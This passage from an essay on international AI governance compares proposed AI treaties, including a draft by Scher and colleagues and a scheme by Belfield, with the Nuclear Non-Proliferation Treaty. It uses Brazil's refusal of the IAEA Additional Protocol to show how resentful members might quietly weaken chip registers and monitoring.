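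How closely an AI treaty resembles the NPT also depends on its terms. The NPT lets some states keep what it forbids to others. The draft by Scher and colleagues imposes the same training limits on the United States and China as on everyone else, and the inequality lies in who judges compliance. That inequality may be easier to accept than the NPT's. Belfield's scheme is closer to the NPT because it sets conditions on chip imports and also proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together.

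Resentment may weaken an AI treaty long before anyone leaves it. Brazil has stayed in the NPT but has long declined to sign the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors more access to look for undeclared nuclear work. It links its refusal to the nuclear powers' failure to disarm. Members of an AI treaty could similarly file chip register entries late, have customs inspect few shipments and refuse new monitoring, without formally rejecting the agreement.
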